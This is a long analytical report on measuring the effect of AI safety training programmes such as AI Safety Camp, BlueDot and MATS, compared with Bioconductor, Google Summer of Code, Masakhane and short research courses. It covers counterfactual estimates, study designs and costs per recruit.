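AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to evaluate it. Arb's Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. They surveyed participants from all the camps. To reduce the bias from who replied, they then looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

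| How they counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if nobody who ignored the survey was converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| Published on AI after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without those who already had related research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

The evaluators thought the last figure was the most reasonable and put the conversion rate at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. With only eight cases, the rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent by chance alone. A larger uncertainty is whether the camp changed the direction of those eight people. The evaluators judged from the participants' histories that it plausibly had, but people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested, and another programme might have taken them. The rate could also be too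 low, because counting publications misses anyone who went into engineering, policy or operations.

Holton and Yagudin estimated that each new researcher would cost $12,000 to $30,000, assuming 100 participants a year and the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The lower figure combines the smaller budget with the lower conversion rate, and the higher figure combines the larger budget with the higher rate. Combining them the other way gives the full range of $6,000 to $60,000. The estimate also assumes that a future camp on the smaller budget would convert participants as well as past camps did. AI Safety Camp quoted only the narrower range when it appealed for money to continue.

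Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in the community. Both they and the organisers could comment on a draft. Holton, who led the evaluation, had no such connection. He had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many there were. He disclosed all this, which makes the estimate easier to trust, but an evaluator chosen and paid by someone other than the organisers would have been better.

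He also compared the camp with other uses of the money. Funding an existing researcher for a year cost about $80,000, while creating a new one cost roughly $40,000. He tentatively preferred creating a new researcher, provided that people are scarcer than money. If the same donor then has to pay that person's salary, the total will be more than $40,000.

Two programmes can each take credit for the same result. MATS quotes the head of Apollo Research saying that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. The organisers of AI Safety Camp list two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among their alumni. Both claims could be true, since Apollo may have needed both programmes, but a donor who adds them together will count Apollo twice. Such overlap is common. In the search of nine fellowships, 21.5 per cent of people had done at least one other fellowship.

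### BlueDot's students two years later

BlueDot offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of about £440 a student. It judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for all 342 online, surveyed them, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety more or less full time. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* gives this as 37 per cent, though 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.

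BlueDot estimated its own effect from what the 105 new people had written in their applications. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course, but its conclusion counts all 20. The course cost about £150,000 in total, which would be £7,500 per additional person if there were 20 and £15,000 per person if there were ten.

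Comparing people's plans with what they later did is a good method because they wrote the plans before anyone knew the outcome. Its weakness is that plans may not predict what people would have done without the course. Someone with no plan in January 2022 might have made one when ChatGPT appeared that November, even without taking a course, so 20 could be too high. Some of the 85 might have given up without help, so it could also be too low. BlueDot did not reliably record attendance in 2022, so the 342 may include people who never came.

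BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* now says that BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, with "100s" working to make AI go well. Even 900 would be 9 per cent, a quarter of the 36 per cent from the 2022 course. A donor therefore shouldn't multiply 36 per cent by the number of students BlueDot teaches today. The lower share doesn't show that the teaching has become worse, because many of the 10,000 finished recently or took a different course.

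### A model of research years

The Center for AI Safety commissioned mathematical models to compare programmes that had no follow-up data. The models estimate how much research people would do with and without a programme, adjusted for ability and relevance, and give the difference in quality-adjusted research years.

The model for professionals covered three events. The estimates were 26 research years from a prize competition that cost $65,000, 360 from a conference workshop that cost $110,000, and 150 from a social event that cost $5,200. Per million dollars, that is about 390 years for the competition, 3,300 for the workshop and 29,000 for the social event.

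The last figure is hard to believe. The whole field had about 400 people in 2022, so if a quality-adjusted year is roughly one ordinary researcher's year, the model's estimate for a single social event equals over four months of the entire field's work. A reader tried to put AI Safety Camp on the same scale. At $30,000 a researcher, a million dollars produces 33 people, or 333 years of work if each stays for ten years. The reader then applied the models' discount of 20 per cent a year, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and assumed that only half of the people would become scientists. This left 75 research years per million dollars, nearly 400 times fewer than for the social event. A gap that large probably reflects the guesses in the models more than the events themselves.

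The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of its assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to be consistent. A commenter on the post could not find the source of an important assumption about researchers' ability in the published code. The Center's introduction to the models describes them as a starting point for discussion. They are useful for that, since anyone who disagrees can change an assumption and see how much the result changes. But the estimates are not reliable enough for a donor to use them to choose between two programmes.

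### Following the people who were turned away

BlueDot already had most of what it needed for a better study, including the plans and career histories of the 108 applicants it turned down in 2022. It could have searched for these applicants online in 2024, as it did for its students. Of the 342 people it accepted, 31 per cent entered the field after applying. If 20 per cent of the rejected applicants had also entered, the course would probably account for only about 11 of the 31 percentage points, or some 37 people.

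A programme can estimate its effect by comparing accepted applicants with rejected applicants who had similar scores and experience. Before it announces its decisions, it should record every applicant's plans, experience and scores, and ask permission to follow them up. One and three years later, someone who does not know who got in should look up every applicant, using the same sources and a written definition of an AI safety job. Looking up the 536 people ARENA rejected for its eighth course would take about 90 hours, at ten minutes each.

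The number of people needed to detect an effect depends mostly on its size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from *p₀* to *p₁* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison of accepted applicants with similar rejected ones needs about 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)]/(*p₁* − *p₀*)² people in each group. If a course raises the share working in AI safety from 30 to 50 per cent, each group needs about 90 people, which is three ARENA courses' worth of accepted applicants. If it raises the share only to 40 per cent, each group needs about 350.

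Having more applicants doesn't completely remove the selection effect. The interviewers may have noticed determination that the scores don't measure, and determined people are more likely to find jobs with or without a course. This design will therefore usually overstate a programme's effect. It is still much better than having no comparison group, and even a volunteer can try it. The organiser of the weekend in Bogotá could ask all his applicants a year later whether they had taken a course or joined a project.

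### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Applicants who just get in are usually very similar to those who just miss. If a programme admits everyone above a fixed score, an analyst can plot applicants' later careers against their scores and look for a jump at the cut-off. People's prospects should otherwise rise smoothly with their scores, so a jump is probably due to the programme. This method works only if staff keep the scores of everyone they reject and don't move favourites across the cut-off.

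It is easy to compare applicants around the wrong cut-off. MATS used its rubric score to decide which applicants mentors would see for summer 2026, but mentors turned most of them down, especially the low scorers. Applicants just above the cut-off were almost as unlikely to become fellows as those just below it, so comparing the two groups would show very little about the fellowship's effect. MATS would have to use each mentor's ranking instead, and compare the last applicants to receive offers with the first ones on the waiting list who never did.

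Comparing applicants on either side of an admission cut-off takes many more people than a lottery, because score and admission are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. If scores are evenly spread around the cut-off and the analyst fits a straight line with the same slope on each side, the study needs four times as many people as a lottery. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent would take about 720. MATS could include 120 people a round, 60 from its lower-ranked offers and 60 from the waiting list, so it would need six rounds, which would take two years at its new rate of three a year.

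The result applies only to borderline applicants, so it might miss a large effect on the best fellows or on people far below the line. But a donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more places wants to know about borderline applicants, because they would fill those places.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

A lottery shows most clearly whether a programme worked, because chance decides who gets in, so the people admitted and those turned away differ in no other systematic way. A programme can limit the lottery to some of its applicants.

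1. The staff reject applicants who clearly fall short and admit those who clearly stand out.
2. They list the people they cannot confidently rank, perhaps 60 for the last ten places, and check that all of them could attend.
3. They draw ten names and do not tell the teachers or mentors who got in this way.
4. Two years later, someone who does not know the result looks up all 60.
5. The analyst compares everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who dropped out.

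With five losers for every winner, detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent takes about 57 winners and 290 losers. Six rounds would be enough. A single course of 30 people would be too small, so small programmes would need to use the same definitions and combine their results. The check in the second step helps keep the study small, because if winners withdrew at the same rate as the people selected for ARENA 8.0, it would need about two-thirds more people.

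Judging by MATS's records, organisers already turn away people they cannot tell apart from those they admit, which weakens any objection they may have that a lottery is unfair to good applicants. Mentors have a stronger objection, because they choose people to suit particular projects. MATS could address this by drawing lots only between applicants whom the same mentor would be equally happy to take.

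Applicants who lose the lottery will pursue other opportunities over the two years. If Lucía, the invented tester from Medellín, had lost a lottery for the fellowship that turned her down, her later success through another fellowship would rightly reduce the first one's measured effect, because she succeeded without it. But a donor who supports every fellowship in the field wants to know what would happen if there were none, which can't be measured with a lottery at just one.

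A lottery doesn't account for displacement either, and can even hide it. Suppose ten winners and ten losers compete for the same ten jobs. Without the fellowship, employers would hire five from each group. With it, they hire seven winners and three losers. Comparing the groups would suggest that the fellowship raised people's chances of being hired from 30 to 70 per cent, but the field has ten researchers either way. Programmes can check for displacement by asking each employer, soon after it hires a graduate, whether it would otherwise have left the post empty or hired someone else, and how much weaker that other person would have been.

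## What open-source and volunteer projects achieved in other fields

AI safety programmes are too young to show what becomes of their volunteers after ten or twenty years. Three projects in other fields have longer or better-documented records. Bioconductor is a shared collection of software for analysing biological data, Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects, and Masakhane is a research community for African languages.

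Bioconductor and Masakhane are well known because they grew, while many other open-source communities have failed for lack of volunteers. The history of these two projects therefore shows what can happen in good conditions, but it is a poor guide to what a new project should expect. The evidence on Summer of Code is less favourable but more reliable, because researchers drew a random sample of participants and checked what they did afterwards.

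### Bioconductor

Robert Gentleman and others started Bioconductor in 2001, when biologists had begun to use DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The first release had 15 software packages, written in the programming language R. By October 2025 there were 2,361, according to *Bioconductor Notes, December 2025* (2025). A small core team runs the project, but other scientists write most of the packages. *Bioconductor* (Carey, 2025) puts the number of contributors at more than 1,000.

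Common data formats let these people build on each other's work. Suppose a laboratory measures 20,000 genes in 40 tumours and stores the results in a table, with one list describing the genes and another describing the patients. If a researcher deletes a faulty sample from the table but not from the list of patients, the later tumours no longer match their patients, and the program may run without an error message. One of Bioconductor's formats keeps the table and both lists together, so deleting a sample removes it from the table and the patient list. A package that uses this format can also pass its results directly to a package that somebody else wrote.

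A scientist who submits a package to Bioconductor gets a reviewer from either the core team or a group of trained volunteers. They discuss the code openly on GitHub, as *Eleven quick tips for writing a Bioconductor package* describes, and after acceptance the author is responsible for fixing bugs. Every package must include a worked example of a typical analysis. Bioconductor's computers run all these examples about once a day for the development version and twice a week for the stable version, so a change that breaks someone else's package soon shows up. Since 2020, first-time developers have also been able to get regular advice from an experienced developer.

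Bioconductor is popular, but nobody knows how many people use it. *Galaxy Helm chart* reports more than 35 million downloads from over 750,000 internet addresses in 2023. According to Bioconductor (2026), monthly downloads doubled to 17.9 million in August 2026, and the number of addresses more than tripled. Automated systems probably caused most of the increase, since the number of biologists can't have tripled in a month. Carey calls the lack of information about actual use a key weakness, because developers cannot tell which widely used functions are slow or faulty.

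Bioconductor was international from early on, though mainly in rich countries. *Bioconductor* (Gentleman, Carey and colleagues, 2004) had 25 authors, in places including Boston, Berkeley, Zurich and Denmark. Yearly conferences began in North America in 2005 and Europe in 2007, but not in Asia until 2015. *Learning and teaching biological data science in the Bioconductor community* (Drnevich, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate effort to reach other regions. Bioconductor used a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, to have 31 people trained as instructors through The Carpentries within two years. Instructors have since organised workshops in Latin America, North Africa and Asia, and there was a course in Nairobi in March 2025. Participants can run the exercises in a web browser, which helps those without a powerful computer.

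These efforts are still small. Since 2022, Bioconductor's instructors have taught the new lessons at least 20 times, sometimes at the existing conferences, to just over 300 people in total. Most of the teaching material is in English, and the only text the project has systematically translated is its code of conduct.

Bioconductor's main weaknesses are money and maintenance. The project says that one grant from the US National Human Genome Research Institute pays for most of its core team, whose budget is about $1.3 million a year. That is less than $600 for each software package. Several other funders, including Microsoft and Amazon, also provide support. In its news report for December 2025, the project described core funding as secure through 2025 and gave no later date.

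Some authors also abandon packages on which many others depend. Carey writes that Bioconductor has no established way to identify such packages or to find someone who can repair them, so developers who barely know the code may have to step in. When Bioconductor announced its spring 2026 release, it was running no daily tests on Windows and was relying on an outside system for Windows and Mac versions. The announcement gives no reason, but Carey had already described a plan to work with the people who run that system, so this may be a planned change rather than a sign of trouble.

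AI safety projects could copy much of Bioconductor's engineering. Inspect Evals has already moved in this direction with its register. Daily testing would help catch evaluations that stop working without anyone noticing. Running five questions from each of 120 evaluations every night would require only 600 questions, although evaluations that take an AI agent hours to complete would need a quicker check. The tests would show whether an evaluation still runs, but not whether it measures anything important. Bioconductor has the same problem, and Carey says it handles the rigour of its tests informally.

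The size of Bioconductor's community would be much harder to copy. Scientists all over the world come to Bioconductor because they need to analyse biological data, and some later contribute a method they developed for their own research. Far fewer people need to evaluate an AI model for their work. Drnevich and colleagues and Carey give a plausible but untested account of why Bioconductor grew. They are members of the project, and nobody has compared it with similar projects that lacked its formats or its reviews.

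### Google Summer of Code

Google has run Summer of Code since 2005. *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code* (Popoola, 2024) reports that the programme has brought more than 19,000 new contributors from 112 countries to over 800 open-source organisations. Applicants write a project proposal, and the organisation's mentors, who are usually regular contributors, decide which to accept. Participants spend about a month getting to know the community and three months writing code. Google pays them in stages if the mentors approve their work. From 2013 to 2015, the full payment was $5,500 per participant.

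Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *How Long and How Much*, tested how well this works as recruitment. They randomly selected 866 of about 3,100 students from those three years, searched for their projects, and identified 367 of the students in the projects' records. They counted these students' commits (saved changes to the code) before, during and after the programme. They classed 307 of the 367 as newcomers because these students had not taken part in the programme before and had contributed nothing before Google announced that year's organisations.

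Projects accepted at least one commit from 319 of the 367 students (87 per cent) at some time, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 82 per cent. During the programme itself, the figure was 59 per cent. Silva and colleagues also give a figure of about 54 per cent for newcomers, which probably covers only part of the period. Even if all 48 students with no accepted commits were newcomers, 84 per cent of newcomers had something accepted.

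Far fewer students kept contributing after the programme ended. The table shows how long afterwards students made their last commit, and on how many days those who stayed had since contributed.

| Last commit after the programme | Newcomers | Median days with a commit | Experienced students | Median days with a commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 55% | not given | 52% | not given |
| More than a month later | 43% | 5 | 47% | 22 |
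| More than six months later | 26% | 9 | 33% | 38.5 |
| More than a year later | 16% | 14 | 23% | 41 |

Someone who made a single commit 13 months later would count as having stayed for more than a year. Half of the newcomers in that group had contributed on 14 days or fewer, so only about 8 in 100 newcomers both stayed more than a year and contributed on more than 14 days. This estimate may still be too high, because Silva and colleagues could not trace more than half of their original sample, and people who leave quickly are probably harder to trace. Students who handed in their summer's work late also count as having stayed for a while.

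Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *Students' Engagement in Open Source Projects*, analysed the same students with survival curves, a medical method for estimating how long people stay when some have not yet left by the end of a study. They estimated that about 15 per cent contributed for more than a year. They found no clear difference in how long newcomers and experienced students stayed, except in 2015.

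Popoola studied 2,456 participants from 2020 to 2023 and found that 63.5 per cent made at least one pull request to the same project after the programme. This counts anyone who ever came back, so the comparable figure in the table is 55 per cent, not 16 per cent. He also included only participants who had linked to their pull requests in their final reports, which probably favours those with work to show. And 70.7 per cent had made a pull request to the project before the programme began. Some may have wanted only to improve their chances of getting in, but others may have planned to contribute anyway.

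No study has followed similar applicants whom Google turned away from Summer of Code, so it isn't known how many participants would have stayed without it. *A Simple NLP-based Approach to Support Onboarding and Retention* (2018) gives rough figures for ordinary newcomers. On the mailing lists of four large open-source projects, about 6 per cent of newcomers stayed, while in another project somewhat fewer than 20 per cent became core contributors. These studies measured different things, so it isn't clear that Summer of Code does better. The stipends alone came to about $34,000 for each newcomer who stayed more than a year. If some would have stayed anyway, the cost for each newcomer who stayed because of the programme was higher.

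*Google Summer of Code* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57 per cent of the students surveyed said they had meant to continue contributing, and 83 per cent said they had done so, at least rarely. Only 14 per cent of the students invited to the survey replied, and the survey and project records cover different samples. Still, the difference between 83 per cent in the survey and 55 per cent in the project records is a good reason to check records as well as asking people.

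Many students had come mainly for the experience. About 44 per cent would not have taken part if they could not put it on their CV. Thirty per cent would not have come without the stipend, but 91 per cent of mentors thought the stipend was essential to students.

### What the Summer of Code results imply for recruitment

If an AI safety programme like Summer of Code counted as a recruit everyone whose code it accepted, it would claim at least 84 recruits for every 100 newcomers, about five times as many as would still be contributing after a year. The organisers of the Inspect Evals cohorts did not report how many volunteers came back. A project can easily find this out by checking, a year later, how many participants have contributed in the last three months and on how many days.

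However, people who leave a project do not always leave the field. Lucía, the invented software tester from Medellín, made three pull requests and then went on to a course and a fellowship. Silva and colleagues' method would count her as lost, although she is the sort of person a field-builder hopes to recruit. An AI safety project therefore needs to count separately the people who work anywhere in AI safety and those who still contribute to its software, because maintainers can use only the second count to estimate how much help to expect.

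Summer of Code also needs many mentors. Google Open Source's *The Mentors of Google Summer of Code 2017* (2017) reports 1,647 mentors on active projects, or roughly four for every three of the 1,206 students in the previous year's programme. Debian, which makes a free operating system, once skipped a year partly because its mentors showed signs of "GSoC fatigue". AI safety has fewer people who can supervise newcomers, and they would tire sooner if they expected most of their students to stay.

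Some students become mentors. Silva and colleagues cite a study of 22 scientific projects in which 18 per cent of students later mentored others, but in their own sample only 12 of 367 had done so by 2015. Many of the 367 had finished too recently to have had the chance to mentor.

Silva and colleagues advise organisations that accept newcomers to invest in mentoring without expecting a long-term commitment. They advise organisations that mainly want work done to choose experienced students. AI safety projects should decide whether they mainly want to bring in newcomers or get work done before they ask for money. Paying an experienced contributor is often a good way to maintain a tool, but it adds nobody new to the field.

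### Masakhane

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning meeting in Africa. *Masakhane* (2020) describes it as an open-source, online research effort to build machine translation for African languages. Its founders wanted to build a community of African language researchers and create the data and tools they needed. They also hoped to learn how to run research across a continent, so that other new communities could use their methods. The paper lists its authors in random order, after a symbol that stands for the whole community.

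By February 2020, more than 25 people had published over 35 translation results for more than 29 languages, according to *Lanfrica* (2020). The project's largest early paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), followed that October with 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Later researchers could compare their systems against these benchmarks, but the benchmarks did not provide a translation service that people could use.

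Masakhane's method depended on recognising that a translation system needs more than programmers. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes how its researchers listed everyone involved and looked for people who should have been talking to each other but were not. Writers had no contact with the people preparing the data, which therefore contained many sentences paired with poor translations. The testers chose unsuitable measures because they had no contact with the people who would use the translations. Masakhane brought all these groups together on GitHub and Slack and offered them mentoring in return for their work.

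In such a project, someone who speaks Fon and French but cannot program can translate sentences, remove pairs that do not match and judge whether a model's output makes sense. Programmers who do not know Fon cannot do this work. Masakhane credited it with authorship. The affiliations listed in the October paper include South Africa's parliament and a college of dental technology in Nigeria, as well as universities and Google Research. Affiliations do not show what training people have, but these are far more varied than usual for a paper on machine translation.

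Masakhane's participants also helped decide how the research would work, so the charge of token participation applies less to it than to Humanity's Last Exam. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* calls Masakhane's success unparalleled but notes that technologists led the work, and recommends talking with the communities of speakers before setting research goals. The technologists often spoke the languages themselves, which helps, but a software engineer in Nairobi may want something different from a farmer who speaks the same language.

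*Power to the People?* (2022) raises a more serious objection, which is that once the data is public, people with enough computing power to use it may gain more from it than the speakers who created it. A student in Kampala can use the data, but a large company can also train a commercial model on it.

Masakhane's funding has grown a great deal since 2019. Its members initially worked on smaller grant-funded projects. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months, or about $1.5 million a year, slightly more than the budget of Bioconductor's core team. Masakhane's African Languages Hub now funds other groups. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports that the hub's LINGUA Africa programme offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus computing credits. The money comes from the Gates Foundation,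 Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports 26 awards from more than 800 applications. Microsoft says the projects cover subjects including maternal health, farming advice and access to justice.

The grants go to universities, non-profits, start-ups and groups of these, and only about 3 per cent of applicants received one. A translator who volunteered in 2020 will benefit only if one of these organisations employs her, and there is very little evidence on whether that happens. According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's staff biographies, one manager has a doctorate in computer science and previously ran research programmes for the Masakhane Research Foundation, overseeing more than $1 million in funding. Nobody seems to have published a study of what happened to the early volunteers, particularly those without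 technical training.

Masakhane is the best example to follow for testing AI systems in languages their developers do not speak. A group in Lagos testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Yoruba could divide the work as Masakhane did, with speakers writing and judging the requests, programmers running them through Inspect, and everyone named as an author. The group should also pay the speakers from the start, because Masakhane did not receive large grants until about six years after it began.

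This approach is much less useful when local knowledge gives people no advantage. A Fon speaker knows things about the language that researchers at a wealthy laboratory do not, but she has no special insight into whether an AI model is hiding its aims.

### Feedback, jobs and access

Volunteers in these three projects could usually find out quickly whether their work was good, use what they learned in several kinds of job, and examine whatever they were working on. AI safety volunteers have these advantages for only some tasks.

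| | How newcomers learn whether their work is good | Who might hire them | What they need access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioconductor | Automatic tests and a reviewer | Universities, hospitals and companies with biological data | Biological data, much of it public, and a web browser |
| Summer of Code | A mentor accepts or rejects the code | Software companies anywhere | Public source code |
| Masakhane | A speaker reads the translation | Universities, start-ups and grant-funded projects | Speakers, texts and some computing power |
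| AI safety tools and ported evaluations | Automatic tests, and comparison with a published score | Software companies, and a few safety organisations | Public code and a model to test |
| New AI safety research | The opinion of experienced researchers, sometimes months later | Mainly safety organisations and AI companies | Sometimes models that only their developers can examine |

The most important factor in choosing tasks for volunteers is how easily they can get feedback on their work. A project can accept help from hundreds of strangers if a test or a quick reading is enough to catch their mistakes. Porting an evaluation mostly meets this condition, because the new version should give roughly the published score, but deciding whether the evaluation is worth having does not. A volunteer could spend two months writing excellent code for a new method of detecting deception and still need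 an experienced researcher to judge whether it detects anything.

How large a programme should be depends partly on the number of jobs in AI safety. Summer of Code had 1,206 participants in 2016, more than the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety for 2025. If an AI safety programme of that size kept 16 per cent of its participants, about 190 more people would be looking for work in the field every year. The rest could still use their programming skills at other employers, but some of those employers make AI systems more capable. Bioconductor does not have this problem when a former contributor joins a drug company. A smaller programme that teaches skills employers are short of would do more good than one that aims for the largest number of contributors.

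Access limits what even skilled volunteers can study. Anyone can read the code of a Bioconductor package, and Masakhane's members could train and inspect their own translation models. AI safety volunteers can do the same only with open models, and what they learn may not be true of more capable models. Organisers should choose questions that people can answer with open models or ordinary paid access, and leave questions about companies' internal systems to organisations such as METR that have agreements with the developers. Volunteers can still help by improving the tools those organisations use.

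## What short courses and fellowships achieved in other fields

Organisers of AI safety courses judge them mostly by participants' feedback. US universities had the same kind of evidence about boot camps for new doctoral students until education researchers followed some of the students for two years and had experts mark their work.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) studied 294 people who began doctorates in the life sciences at 53 American institutions in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them had attended a boot camp (two days to two weeks) or a bridge programme (four to eight weeks) in the summer before or after their first year. The other 246 had attended neither. ARENA lasts five weeks, about as long as a bridge programme.

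Each student handed in a research proposal or report that they had written alone, before the doctorate and at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists marked each piece without knowing who had written it, giving up to three points for each of several skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis and drawing conclusions from data. The students also rated their own abilities and answered questions about their supervisors, their departments and whether they felt they belonged. The researchers checked the publications that students reported.

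Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had attended and students who had not. They found two differences that were significant at the 5 per cent level when they adjusted for gender, and four when they also adjusted for earlier research experience, ethnicity and whether the student came from abroad. All of these differences favoured the students who had not attended. However, chance would produce about six such results in 115 comparisons, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

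Feldon and colleagues had expected to find no benefit, because people usually learn more when teaching is spread over a long period. In an earlier study, first-year students who took a statistics course over six months did better in tests than those who covered the same material in eight weeks. People also tend to feel they learn more from concentrated teaching, which may be why boot camps get good ratings. A second explanation is that boot camps teach some skills too early. Doctoral students seem to improve little at designing experiments until they can use the literature to frame a question.

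### How much the null result rules out

These students were not randomly assigned to boot camps. If universities sent their weakest students, doing as well as everyone else afterwards would suggest that the boot camps helped. If the keenest students volunteered, the comparison would make the boot camps look more effective than they were. Feldon and colleagues' adjustments reduce both problems but cannot remove them.

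The study also leaves out 23 students who abandoned their doctorates. Universities run these programmes partly to stop people leaving, but if a boot camp persuaded a struggling student to stay, the study would not count this as a benefit.

The study also had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit reliably. The standard error of a difference between groups of 48 and 246 is about √(1/48 + 1/246), or 0.16 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit in any one comparison, the benefit has to be about 2.8 times that, or 0.44 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 67th percentile. The study would miss a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations slightly more than half the time.

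However, if boot camps had improved every outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, nearly half of the 115 comparisons should have shown a statistically significant benefit, and none did. The comparisons are not independent, because many of the measures overlap, but a moderate benefit on every measure still looks unlikely.

A benefit limited to one skill is much harder to exclude. Only 21 of the 48 participants had been to a programme that taught academic writing. If that teaching improved their writing by half a standard deviation, the average for all 48 would rise by 0.22 standard deviations, and the study would have less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The evidence on programming, which 23 participants had studied, is weaker still, because none of the survey questions or marking criteria that Feldon and colleagues describe tests whether a student can write a program.

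Some supervisors worry that career workshops and internships will distract doctoral students from research. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues, 2021) compared students at ten American universities who took part in such activities with those who did not. Participants took no longer to finish their doctorates and published just as much. Students who were behind with their research may have stayed away, so this comparison has the same weakness as Feldon's.

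### The reply from The Carpentries

The Carpentries runs two-day workshops that teach researchers to program and manage data. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, the organisation's reply to Feldon and colleagues, Karen Word and eight contributors accepted that spreading the same hours over several weeks is better, and that nobody should choose a short course to teach a lot of material when a longer one is available. They defended short courses on the grounds that a longer one often isn't available, because there are too few teachers or because learners have jobs.

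Word's group objected that the study combined programmes with different aims. If one boot camp teaches statistics and another helps students settle in, each may succeed at its aim while the average shows no effect. The calculation for academic writing supports this objection.

They also pointed out that doctoral students are an unusual audience, because those who miss a boot camp will learn many of the same skills over the next few years anyway. A biologist who misses a programming workshop may never get another lesson. This objection matters for AI safety because participants differ in what else is available to them. In a city with no other teaching on the subject, someone who misses a short course has no local alternative. A participant who goes straight from ARENA to a research fellowship is closer to Feldon's students, because the fellowship might have taught them much of the same material.

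The Carpentries designs its workshops around what people can learn in two days. Instructors are trained to teach a few skills that learners can use immediately, rather than try to cover everything. They write code in front of the class, and when they make mistakes, they show how to recover from them. Learners who get stuck put a coloured sticky note on their laptop, and a helper comes over without interrupting the lesson. Instructors expect people to learn most of what they need on their own afterwards, so they aim mainly to build confidence, motivation and better working habits.

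### What the workshop surveys found

*Analysis of the Carpentries' Long-Term Feedback Survey* (Jordan, Marwick and colleagues, 2017) reports on 476 people who had attended a Carpentries workshop at least six months earlier. The share not using programming languages or similar tools fell from 17 per cent before the workshop to 5 per cent afterwards, and the share using them every day rose by 14.5 percentage points. More than three-quarters felt more confident with the tools. But 15 per cent of those who answered a separate question were not using the tools they had learned, and only 27 per cent thought the workshop had contributed to their academic writing. Twenty-six had become instructors.

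Respondents had to remember how often they had programmed before the workshop, which most had attended more than a year earlier. Only about 6 or 7 per cent of those who received the survey seem to have answered it. Jordan, Corvellec and colleagues (2018), in *Short-format Workshops Build Skills and Confidence for Researchers to Work with Data*, explain that they lost the exact number of invitations because the mailing service kept it for only 30 days. Their database held nearly 9,200 addresses, and 80 per cent of the emails were delivered, before any losses to spam filters.

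In one paper's survey, 65 per cent of respondents had gained confidence in working with data. So few people replied that the share among everyone who received the survey email could be anywhere from about 4 to 98 per cent.

Later surveys have not solved this problem. The Carpentries (2018) reports a total of 621 replies and a completion rate of 80 per cent, which is the share of people who finished the survey after starting it, not a response rate. The Carpentries (2020) reports another 263 replies and gives no response rate. Most of those people had attended within the previous six months, so their answers reveal less about lasting effects. The Carpentries lists no later long-term survey among its impact reports.

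Word argues that self-assessment is a suitable way to measure confidence and daily habits. This is true of confidence, but habits often leave records that researchers can check. The Carpentries could ask learners for permission to look at public code they wrote before and after a workshop. Researchers who checked project records for Google Summer of Code found a much lower rate of continued contribution than students had reported in a survey.

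### Thirty experts on how to improve short courses

By 2023, some of the people behind the reply had become more critical of short courses. Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, in *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training*, include Jason Williams and three others who had contributed to it. They call Feldon's study the most extensive independent one so far and warn that short courses may teach much less than people realise. (They also misreport its conclusion. They write that Feldon's group wanted more money spent on improving short courses, when in fact it suggested that the money might do more good elsewhere.)

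Thirty experts took part, including representatives of The Carpentries and Bioconductor. They used a Delphi method, in which experts comment on proposals and revise them until they agree. At a three-day meeting in May 2022 they began with 19 draft recommendations, which became 14. Several would be useful to an organiser in AI safety:

- Test what learners already know, so that instructors can adjust the teaching.
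- Plan how people will continue to learn on their own after the course.
- Publish teaching materials in a form that others can find and reuse.
- Share the infrastructure for evaluation, so that each small programme does not have to build its own.
- Train instructors and give them a recognised credential.

Williams and colleagues also advise against using a short course alone when it doesn't suit the aim. Two days can be enough to update a skill, but learning a complex set of skills or becoming proficient in a new discipline will probably take longer. Most newcomers to AI safety research need this longer training, so organisers should treat even a five-week course as one step of several.

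The 14 recommendations are expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that following all of them makes a course more effective. Many of the experts run short courses, which gives them practical knowledge but also a reason to want the format to survive. Some teach abroad, but they all came from ten countries in North America, Europe and Oceania, so an organiser in Lagos or Medellín should check the advice against local conditions.

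### Meeting more than once

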